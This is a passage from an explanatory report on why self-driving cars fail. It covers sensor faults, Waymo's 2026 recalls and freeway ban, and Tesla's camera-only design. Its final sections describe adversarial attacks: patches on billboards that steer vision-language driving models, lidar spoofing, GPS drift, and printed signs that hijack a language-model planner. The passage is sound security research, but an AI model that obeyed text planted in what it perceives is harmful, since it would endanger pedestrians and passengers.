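Fusion clearly helped, although the program depended much more on lidar than on cameras. Real dirt could do more harm than these figures suggest. Random deletion thins the lidar points evenly, whereas a splash of mud removes everything in one direction and could hide a whole pedestrian. The camera blur was also mild. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) found in a companion dataset, *Occluded nuScenes*, that haze of this kind altered the images far less than simulated dirt did. Their simulated contamination lowered the scores of three perception programs by 14 to 28 percent.

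*MambaFusion* (2026) reports that miscalibrating the cameras by 1 degree and 10 centimetres lowered nuScenes' own 100-point detection score by 5.3 points. With software that had learned to realign the camera and lidar data, the drop was 3.2 points. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp compared four fusion programs under the same 3-degree mismatch between camera and lidar. Scores fell sharply when the lidar had turned but only slightly when the camera had, because the programs locate objects mainly by lidar.

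Software that maps lanes from camera images can be even more sensitive. In *MapLightning* (2026), the largest rotation errors in the calibration values cut an existing method's score on nuScenes from 26.7 to 12.8, and the largest position errors cut it to 7.5. The new method stayed at 35.3 because it does not use those values. But the test changed only the calibration values. When a real camera moves, its images change too, so the test does not show that the new method would cope.

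In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that lidar detection improved as snow got heavier in two winter datasets. Falling snow added noise, but vehicles in heavier snow returned more lidar points. Yang and Bos suspect that settled snow makes vehicles larger and less mirror-like. A developer who tested only on such recordings might conclude that snow is harmless, but a pedestrian who has just stepped outside would have no coating of snow to make them easier to detect.

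### Finding a fault and responding to it

In the factory, technicians place the car in front of targets at known positions and calculate the angle and position of each sensor. Depots can repeat this after a repair. Target-based calibration is still more accurate than the methods a car can use on the road, according to Tahiraj and colleagues in *Cal or No Cal?*, but it is valid only until a sensor shifts.

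Between visits, the car can check its lidar's alignment from how objects appear to move. If the lidar has turned, a pole straight ahead appears to slide sideways as the car drives towards it. *FlowCalib* trains a neural network to recognise this pattern. On the nuScenes dataset, it caught 90 percent of errors between 2 and 5 degrees and 80 percent of those between 0.5 and 2 degrees. But it also raised false alarms for 26 percent of the aligned samples, and it caught only a quarter of the errors that only tilted the lidar up or down.

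The car can also compare two sensors with each other. The detector in *Cal or No Cal?* checks whether lidar points match the camera image. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, it classified about 99 percent of samples correctly and raised no false alarms. That test used 4,541 frames, less than eight minutes of driving, so it would probably have missed a rate of one false alarm an hour, which would make the detector useless in a fleet. Both detectors also treat an error of 0.2 degrees as acceptable, so neither is designed to catch the 0.35-metre displacement.

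A mismatch between two sensors does not show which one has moved. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp note that existing software learns to correct the lidar to match the camera, which makes the error worse if the camera is the one that moved. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) proposes a confidence check before the system accepts a correction. The researchers tested the check on artificial drift and do not claim that it improves vehicle control.

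Dirt needs a different check, which looks for marks that stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves past, since these are probably on the lens. Neural networks can learn to outline such marks, but their published scores may be too high. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found imprecise labels and data leakage (overlap between test and training material) in WoodScape, a standard dataset for this task. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides another way to test these monitors, with 600 clips that have artificial camera faults at five levels of severity and are paired with clean originals.

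Once the car has found dirt, it can spray the sensor with water or air and check again. If the view is still blocked, the ADS should stop relying on that sensor and work out whether the others can cover the same area. It may also have to slow down. Suppose a car on a wet road takes half a second to begin braking and then slows at 5 m/s². With 100 metres of reliable detection, it can stop in time from about 65 mph. If dirt or fog halves that range, it can stop in time only from about 45 mph or less. A car that can no longer drive at any speed suited to the road has to leave service.

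### Why backup sensors fail together

A second sensor protects the car only if it keeps working when the first one fails. The earlier figure of one joint miss in 100 million, for two sensors that each miss one object in 10,000, holds only if their misses are independent. Suppose instead that both sensors miss objects only in low sun, which affects one encounter in 1,000, and that each then misses one object in 10. Each sensor still misses one object in 10,000 overall, but both miss the same object once in 100,000 encounters, 1,000 times as often as the earlier figure.

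Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one problem affects several sensors at once. *SARFusion* (2026) notes that weather and light often affect the whole scene, while other problems may affect single objects. Spray from a truck can coat the cameras and lidar together, and if they share a washer pump or power supply, one fault can affect them all. Fog weakens both cameras and lidar because both rely on light. Adding radar helps more in fog than adding another camera, because radio waves pass through fog more easily than light does.

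Sensors can also give readings that are consistent with each other but wrong. If the roof rack that holds the cameras and lidar turns by 0.2 degrees, the sensors stay aligned with each other but not with the car. Comparing their readings won't reveal the error, so the car has to check them against its own motion or a map.

The sensors also share fusion software, which combines their data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) warns that simple ways of combining sensors can let bad data from one contaminate the combined picture. Developers can test for this by corrupting several sensors' data at once. Possenti and colleagues have published 94 routines for adding faults to recorded data, because existing datasets concentrate on weather and contain few hardware, calibration or combined faults.

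### From a few prototypes to thousands of cars

Engineers who work on the same few cars every day can wipe the lenses each morning and repeat a failed recording. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), a research dataset, was recorded with an inertial unit whose clock drifted and whose data sometimes dropped out for up to 0.4 seconds. The researchers jerked the car at the start and end of each recording to align the clocks, and filled the gaps afterwards. A robotaxi has to cope with such a gap while driving, and at 30 metres per second it would cover 12 metres in 0.4 seconds.

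Large fleets also need sensor repairs on an industrial scale. Each of Uber's test cars in Tempe carried 20 cameras, radars and lidars. If each sensor needed repair once every five years, Uber's 40 cars would need about three repairs a week, while 4,000 similar cars would need 44 a day. An operator that size needs written limits for each sensor, a record of every part it replaces and a test that each car must pass before it leaves the depot.

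Depots can introduce errors too. If a calibration target stands 0.2 degrees out of line, every car calibrated against it has the same error, even though the car's sensors agree with one another. In a large fleet, hundreds of cars pass the same buildings every day, so the operator can compare their measurements and find a car, or a whole depot, that differs from the rest.

### Cameras alone or mixed sensors

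Most robotaxi developers combine cameras with lidar and radar, but Tesla relies on cameras. Cameras are cheap and light, and a car with one type of sensor has fewer parts to align with each other. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two further arguments from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. He says that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough, and that Tesla's cameras became so good that radar was adding more noise than information.

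Research gives the second argument some support. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) reports that benchmarks consistently show standard fusion programs failing to locate objects reliably once the lidar signal fails. But a degraded lidar was still better than none in the tests by Kumar and colleagues, where cameras paired with one scored 50.1 and clean cameras alone scored 35.6. Tesla's software is different and may make better use of camera data, so the gap could be smaller for its cars.

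Tesla's driverless service shows that a camera-based car can carry passengers without a safety driver, but its mileage is still too small and too poorly defined to show how safe it is. Waymo's record is better documented, but its maps and operating limits also differ from Tesla's, so the record does not show how much lidar itself contributes to safety.

The strongest evidence against relying on cameras alone comes from crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that the agency had linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to the system failing to recognise that glare, dust or something similar had impaired its cameras, or failing to warn the driver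 until just before the crash. In many cases, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Jalopnik goes too far in saying that such conditions have little effect on radar or lidar, since fog shortens lidar's range considerably. But the nine crashes expose a weakness in Musk's comparison with human eyes. A driver dazzled by the sun usually knows it and can slow down, while a camera-only car has to detect the problem from images that the glare has spoiled. Radar can detect a vehicle that is missing from the images, which gives the software an independent reason to brake. The crashes do not give a crash rate, however, or prove that radar would have prevented any of them.

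Tesla's engineers may have studied this question. In July, NHTSA ordered the company to supply records about an internal document whose title in the Chinese report translates as "Radar saves us", according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays Electrek's reporting. The article also says Musk privately accepted that high-resolution radar with cameras would outperform cameras alone, but thought no available radar was good enough. If so, he objected partly to the radars of the time, and high-resolution models have since become common.

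## When roads and conditions change

A car with clean, well-aligned sensors can still get into trouble when the road differs from the one its developers prepared for. It may leave its ODD, for example when a storm floods the street ahead. A road inside the ODD may also change, as when a crew closes a freeway lane overnight but the car's map still shows it as open. Or the car may encounter something unlike the data its models were trained on, such as a barrier that appears in none of the recordings. Engineers call this last problem distribution shift.

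Each problem has its own remedy. An operator can keep cars off roads that are likely to flood, send out a corrected map, or collect new recordings and retrain the model. But one event can cause all three. A night-time closure makes the map wrong and may involve signs that the model has rarely seen. If the developer excluded active roadworks from the ODD, a closure for roadworks also takes the car outside its design limits.

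### What an average score hides

Suppose a test set has 100,000 freeway images, and 200 of them show a lane closed by cones. A model that classifies 99.5 percent of the ordinary images correctly but recognises only half of the closures scores 99.4 percent overall. A model that does equally well on the ordinary images and recognises every closure scores 99.5 percent. The overall scores make the models look nearly identical because closures are only 0.2 percent of the test set.

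Engineers can avoid this by scoring closures separately, but only if they thought to treat closures as a category and collected enough examples. A kind of closure missing from the test set can't lower the score.

Rare situations also become routine as a fleet grows. If a situation occurs once every million miles, a test fleet that drives 10,000 miles a week encounters it about once every two years, and its engineers might reasonably treat it as a freak event. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so it encounters the same situation about four times a week. Because its cars share their software, several may make the same mistake at the same place.

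### How a car can notice that something has changed

An ODD monitor compares current conditions with the limits the developer wrote down. Location, time of day and speed limit are easy to check against a map and a clock. Rain and fog are harder, and the monitor may have to infer them from weather reports and how far the lidar can detect objects. Floodwater is harder still, because its surface hides the road and gives little sign of its depth.

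The car detects changes to the road by comparing its sensor data with its map. A row of cones across a mapped lane, for example, suggests a closure. But a mismatch can also occur when a truck hides a lane line or the car miscalculates its own position. An operator can reduce such errors by updating the fleet's map only after several cars report the same change, but several cars then have to encounter a closure before the map shows it.

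Uncertainty estimates are meant to show when a model's output is unreliable, which matters most when conditions differ from those in the training data. A typical classifier gives a score to each category it was trained on and uses the highest score as its confidence. If those categories are only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, it has to divide its confidence among the three even when the object is a sofa in the road, and it may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. One remedy is an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as a warning. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested several methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* on data that differed more and more from the training data. Ensembles did best on most measures, but the estimates became less reliable as the data shifted.

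Other detectors look for unfamiliar input directly. They compare a network's internal description of a new image with its descriptions of the training images, and raise an alarm if the new one is far from all of them. But unfamiliar input is often harmless, and these detectors can miss dangers made up of familiar things. They might raise an alarm at a new advertisement on the side of a bus but not at a closed lane, where the cones and asphalt are ordinary and only their arrangement matters.

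### The false-alarm problem

A detector that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of normal frames, it raises 360 false alarms an hour.

Suppose 36 of those frames, or 3.6 seconds of each hour, really do show something unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 percent of them. About 34 of its roughly 394 alarms are then correct, so more than nine in ten are false. A car that braked for every alarm would be unusable and would make rear-end crashes more likely.

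An obvious way to reduce false alarms is to wait for three alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in a million frames, or once every 28 hours per car. Even at that rate, a fleet with 1,000 cars on the road would have about 36 false alarms an hour.

Errors in successive frames are correlated, however, because the same odd billboard stays in view. If each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next frame, the 360 alarms arrive in about 36 bursts averaging ten frames each. About 29 of those bursts last at least three frames, so the rule removes only about a fifth of the interruptions. It also delays the response to a real hazard by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels nearly 6 metres.

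Engineers can raise the detector's alarm threshold, but it will then miss more real problems. They can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. Easing off the accelerator for a weak warning does little harm, but stopping in a live freeway lane creates a new danger, so the car should need much stronger evidence before it stops.

### Waymo's freeway construction zones

Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company eventually allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. By late November 2026, Waymo had recalled its software twice because cars kept entering closed lanes.

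Waymo described the spring incidents to the federal regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn dates come from its second filing, 26E086, as reported by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* and Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
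| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software on every car capable of driverless operation |
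| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo makes a change to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars driverless Waymos from the state's freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo says it has paused freeway driving nationwide |
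| 19 November | Waymo files the second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, without a finished remedy |

Press reports disagree with the filings on some dates. Engadget puts the return to freeways in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says it started in Phoenix on 29 July. Waymo may have sent cars out without paying passengers from 25 June, which would reconcile the dates, but none of these accounts confirms that it did.

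The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, probably the three in the filing for 9 November. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, relaying the Associated Press, dates a construction-zone incident to 5 November, but it describes only one car, and that incident may be one of the eight earlier ones. If the filing's date is right, the Burlingame cars entered the closure three days after Waymo made a change meant to keep its cars away from closed lanes.

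In the June filing, Waymo said that its software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault, but they can combine. A simplified planner with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a truck is merging sharply ahead of a self-driving car, and the next lane is empty because it is closed off with cones. The planner assigns a penalty of 8 points to staying in the current lane, 20 to driving in a closed lane, and none to driving in an open one. If the software assigns a 100 percent probability to the closure, the car stays in its lane because 8 is less than 20. If it assigns only a 30 percent probability, the expected penalty for moving over is 6, so the car drives between the cones. If engineers had set the closed-lane penalty at only 5 points, the car would move over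 even at 100 percent.

Raising the penalty to 100 points would keep the car out in all these cases. But it would also keep it out of an open lane whenever the software estimated a 10 percent chance of a closure, even when that lane was the best way to avoid a crash. Engineers therefore have to improve the software's recognition of closures as well as its priorities.

Waymo's June update was meant to do both, and also to slow the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Slowing matters because the cars had entered these zones "at speed". Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that his car accelerated despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and made more remote assistance available.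 Those measures suit the Phoenix incidents because those closures were planned.

The filings list 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts are not enough to tell whether the update improved the cars, because Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring, the June filing mentions "other events" that it does not count, and the number of freeway miles in each period is missing. If the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the incident rate could have fallen substantially, though clearly not far enough.

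Waymo began installing the update eight days after deciding on the recall and started returning to freeways nine days after that. This timing raises a question about the evidence behind the update. NHTSA's original copy of the filing, from 17 June, describes the remedy only in general terms, and the amended version of 2 July lists the improvements, but neither describes the tests that persuaded Waymo the software was ready. A test set built from the Phoenix and Bay Area incidents would show that the software could handle those closures, much as Uber's simulation showed that new software could handle the Tempe crash, but it would be weaker evidence that the software could handle an unfamiliar arrangement of cones.

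The DMV also cited a Waymo that tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this clears the road ahead so crews can remove debris or deal with a crash. According to Freedom Bunker, several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars before it stayed back. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

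A traffic break closes a road without cones, signs or advance notice, so a list of planned closures would not help. The June update had improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but Waymo said this applied when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it may not have applied on I-280. The date of the I-280 incident is also uncertain. SlashGear gives 6 November, while Rivers places it a day after the Burlingame entries, which would be 10 November going by the filing's date.

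The California DMV barred Waymo from driverless service and driverless testing on freeways, using powers it had adopted in April. It said Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. According to ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV complained that this had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. The order has no end date. Before it is lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

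Waymo points out that none of the autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk is low. If each had the same independent chance of ending in a collision, that chance could be as high as nearly one in four, at 95 percent confidence. It may be far lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid people in a closed lane. But road crews rely on closures to keep traffic away from them, and a freeway-speed collision with a worker on foot would probably be fatal, so the DMV had good reason to act before one happened.

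Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents further incidents there, but Waymo needs evidence about freeway driving to lift the ban. It can now gather that evidence only with people at the wheel, and, as in Tempe, their skill will make it harder to tell how the software would have done alone.

### Flooded roads and hand signals

Self-driving software can detect a hazard and still choose the wrong response. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio.

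The software had already detected the water, so a better detector of unfamiliar input would probably not have saved this car. The software lacked a rule, or a strong enough one, to stop for water that might be impassable. Loba and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their example of a truck that could detect a snowstorm and keep driving.

Waymo responded the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. An operator can restrict where and when its cars drive much sooner than it can write and test new driving software, but the protection depends on predicting where water will collect. The recall in May covered 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe a permanent remedy.

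CBS News reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The restrictions of 20 April therefore did not prevent this, perhaps because they applied only to higher-speed roads.

The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns a change that lasts only minutes, when police direct traffic by hand and their signals override the lights and signs that the car's software normally follows. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the most detailed account of the 8 May crash behind the recall. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that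 the car followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view.

If that account is right, the car treated the instruction as expired once the officer was out of sight. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there and still wanted them to wait. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness, because it discarded the woman's movement history whenever it reclassified her. An ADS needs to store an instruction and have a rule for when it expires, since otherwise the car would keep waiting at the junction after the officer had left.

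Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash. It still has to show that the change works in traffic. NHTSA is already asking whether an earlier update stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, as intended.

### Moving to a new city or climate

Expansion changes many conditions at once, including the vehicles on the road. In *ST3D*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) trained a lidar detector on Waymo's American recordings and tested it on cars in KITTI, the German dataset. The detector scored 27.5 out of 100 on a strict test of each car's position and size in three dimensions, compared with 73.5 when the same detector was trained on KITTI.

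Much of the gap arose because the cars in the American recordings are larger. When the researchers adjusted the American training data to match the average size of German cars, the score rose to 59.2. It reached 73.4, almost level with local training, when the detector also learned from its own most confident guesses on unlabelled German recordings. The two datasets also used different lidars, so the result does not isolate the effect of geography. Still, it suggests that a developer can sometimes close a large gap with little effort once it knows what has changed.

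Weather can have a similar effect on cameras. In *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues trained a detector on clear street images and tested it on similar images with artificial fog. It scored 18.8 out of 100, and 27.6 after adapting with unlabelled foggy images. Current detectors should do better, but the method is still useful. A developer can withhold one city or one type of weather from training and measure how much performance drops there.

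Driving in a new place also involves more than detecting cars. Cities differ in how crews lay out roadworks, where water collects and how police direct traffic, and a developer may learn of some differences only after its cars arrive. Waymo's crash record covers five areas with little snow, so it is weak evidence about winter driving in Denver, where the company opened in September.

Some developers hope that larger models will make each move easier. An end-to-end model uses one learned network to turn sensor data into a driving plan, so engineers don't write separate rules for each step. If the model has also been trained on text and images from across the internet, it may correctly interpret a flagger's sign or a flooded underpass even if its driving recordings contain neither. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports strong results for a model of this kind, which Waymo researchers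 built on Google's Gemini. It also reports that the model could process only a few image frames, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a great deal of computing.

Good benchmark results for such models may be weak evidence of how they will drive on unfamiliar roads. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues tested a simple planner on nuScenes. It received only the car's own motion and a basic navigation command, with no view of the road, yet it scored about as well as leading end-to-end models on common measures. Nearly three quarters of the dataset consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing at the current speed is usually right. The test also compares the planned path with what a human driver did, so the planner's mistakes never affect what happens next.

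A larger model's broader knowledge should help most when a car fails to recognise an object or situation. It would help less when the planner sets too small a penalty for entering a closed lane, or detects floodwater but drives on. To support the claim that a larger model copes better with change, a developer would need to test it and the older system on the same closures, floods and hand signals, in a city that neither had trained on. The developer would need to count false stops as well as missed hazards.

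## Deliberate interference with sensors and perception

Someone could deliberately change a road scene to make a self-driving car go wrong, using a printed pattern, a laser or a misleading sign. An attacker can look for the situation the software handles worst and repeat it, whereas weather and roadworks occur regardless of how well the software copes. Attackers may also break into a vehicle's software or networks, but the methods in this section all work from outside, through what the sensors receive.

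### Why a small change can fool a classifier

An image classifier turns an image *x*, a long list of pixel brightnesses, into a score for each category. During training, engineers adjust the network *f* to reduce a loss *L*, which measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker leaves the network alone and changes the image, looking for the perturbation *δ* that makes the loss as large as possible:

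maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

Here *y* is the correct label, and *ε* is a limit small enough that a person would hardly notice the change.

A simplified classifier shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a 100-by-100 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, adds the results, and labels the image a stop sign if the total is above zero. An image of a stop sign scores 1.5. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2, to −0.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.02.

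Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes to the input they often behave roughly like such a sum. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each pixel.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, compared noise chosen by an attacker with random noise on an image-editing program built on a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text. With each pixel changed by at most about 6 percent of the brightness range, the chosen noise made the program adopt the attacker's plan in 94 percent of cases, compared with under 3 percent for random noise. The chosen noise worked on two other models in only 3 percent and 1 percent of cases, and the researchers' attempts to improve this raised the rate to 14 percent at most. The method would therefore be much less useful to an attacker without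 a copy of the car's own model.

### From a stored image to a moving car

Somebody beside a road cannot edit the camera's pixels. They can only change part of the scene, and the car then views it from changing distances and angles, in whatever light there is. Attackers allow for this by looking for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

maximise E[*L*(*f*(*T*(*x*, *δ*)), *y*)] over *δ*

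*T* places the pattern in the scene with a random size, angle and brightness, and E averages over those choices. The pattern no longer has to be faint, but it has to look like something that belongs in the scene, such as an advertisement.

The car's camera also captures the pattern many times. If an altered stop sign fooled the classifier in 90 percent of frames and the frames were independent, the chance of fooling it in 20 consecutive frames would be about 12 percent. The real chance is higher because successive frames are similar, but the attacker still needs a long run of successes. Many commercial sign readers store a sign once they have recognised it, so one correct frame can defeat an attempt to hide it. This may be a major reason why published attacks work much less well on commercial systems than laboratory results suggested. Storing signs could also help an attacker who wants the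 car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one wrong frame may then be enough.

A printed pattern also has little effect on lidar or radar. To hide a pedestrian from a car that uses cameras, lidar and radar, an attacker would have to defeat all three at once or exploit a weakness in how the software combines their data.

### Altered signs and printed patterns

In the best-known demonstration, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A research classifier, which was not driving the car, classified the sign as a speed limit sign in most frames. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition during real driving.

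Recent work has moved from signs to models that plan the driving. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models that combine vision and language in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, a pattern on a bus shelter was meant to make the model accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crosswalk. In the other, a pattern on a highway billboard was meant to make it turn right into a concrete barrier.

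Across both scenes, the models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5 to 76 percent of frames, compared with about 4 to 6 percent without the patterns. The failures lasted for six to eight consecutive frames taken half a second apart, or about three seconds, so waiting for three frames to agree would not have filtered them out.

The models had only one camera, with no lidar or radar to check it against, and the figures are for recommendations, not collisions. The researchers also queried a model about 6,000 times to design each pattern. Robotaxi operators don't give the public that kind of access, although a leaked copy of the software would provide it.

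*Off the Rails* (2026) tested four end-to-end planners on recorded driving. On one recording, a printed pattern succeeded against all four, while a random texture had no systematic effect. The pattern mostly produced planned paths that ended in frontal collisions, and none that left the road. Because the driving was recorded, the experiment could not show whether a planner would have corrected itself a moment later.

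### False and missing lidar returns

Because lidar relies on reflections of its own laser pulses, an attacker can disrupt it with other laser light. Carefully timed pulses can make the lidar detect an object that isn't there, while a flood of pulses can drown out the reflections from a real one. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting it. Some also check that returning light carries the lidar's own pulse pattern, a feature called fingerprinting. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other. A much more elaborate fingerprint would require more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

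Until recently, tests of lidar spoofing on moving targets had reached only about 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues at a 2025 security conference, reported tests at up to 60 km/h. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar along a private road towards a pedestrian standing two metres outside the lane, while a roadside device tried to hide the pedestrian from the lidar. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The second lidar used fingerprinting and a different detector.

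| Distance to pedestrian | First lidar, attacked | First lidar, no attack | Second lidar, attacked | Second lidar, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

A car travelling at 60 km/h and relying on the first lidar alone would probably have detected the pedestrian too late, because it needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers before braking begins. With the second lidar, the detector missed the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres about half the time with or without the attack, so misses at that range are weak evidence of the attack's effect.

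Software did not drive the car at those speeds. To test a whole vehicle, the team used a small one running Autoware.ai, an older version of the open-source driving software, which detected objects by lidar. Under attack at 5 km/h, the vehicle failed to detect an inflatable car and drove into it; without the attack, it stopped 7 metres short. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a ghost wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. The tests show that the attack can reach a fast car's lidar and can defeat a slow vehicle's driving software, but they do not show what would happen to a robotaxi that also has cameras and radar. Before publishing, the team warned companies that use lidar.

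How much those other sensors help depends on the fusion software. *SoK* (2025), a review that follows sensor attacks to their effect on the vehicle's behaviour, finds that several lidar attacks lead to a crash only if lidar dominates the fusion. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) attacked lidar without a laser, using mirror-like surfaces to add or hide objects, and triggered hazardous driving in Autoware.

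Sato and colleagues recommend detecting the attack itself, since a flood of pulses leaves an unusually random pattern of points that software should be able to recognise. The car could then slow down. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) propose comparing scans from neighbouring vehicles because, they argue, an attacker can usually target only one vehicle at a time. This requires another suitable car nearby and a way to trust its messages.

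### Dazzled cameras and false positions

A bright light aimed at a camera saturates its pixels, much as low sun does, and hides whatever lies in that direction. Software can recognise a saturated area quite easily, and other cameras may cover part of it. Some light attacks are harder to spot. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) describes reflecting an infrared laser off traffic signs. People cannot see the reflected light, but a camera without an infrared filter can detect it. A filter removes most of that light but may make the camera less sensitive at night.

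Satellite positioning signals can be forged because they are weak when they reach the ground. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes how false signals could lead a vehicle off its route. A sudden jump of 20 metres is easy to reject, because the car's wheel sensors and inertial unit show that it did not move that far. A slow drift is more dangerous, because each step is small enough to pass for ordinary error. If the false position moves sideways by 10 centimetres a second, it is off by a metre after ten seconds, which is more than the 0.9 metres that a centred car has to spare in a freeway lane.

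The defence is to measure position in another way, usually by matching lidar scans or camera images to a map. A robotaxi that does this can treat satellite positioning as a rough guide and ignore it when the two disagree. But map matching may also be vulnerable, as *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack that made a real robot misjudge its position by spoofing its lidar.

### Written text that changes the driving

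Driving software built on a language model can read words in the scene, which could help it understand a flagger's sign but also lets anyone try to influence the car with printed text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percent on average.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to mislead DriveLM, a research system that asks a language model questions about camera images and then picks an action. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the signs produced the attackers' chosen action in 82 percent of images not used to design the signs, compared with 2 percent without a sign.

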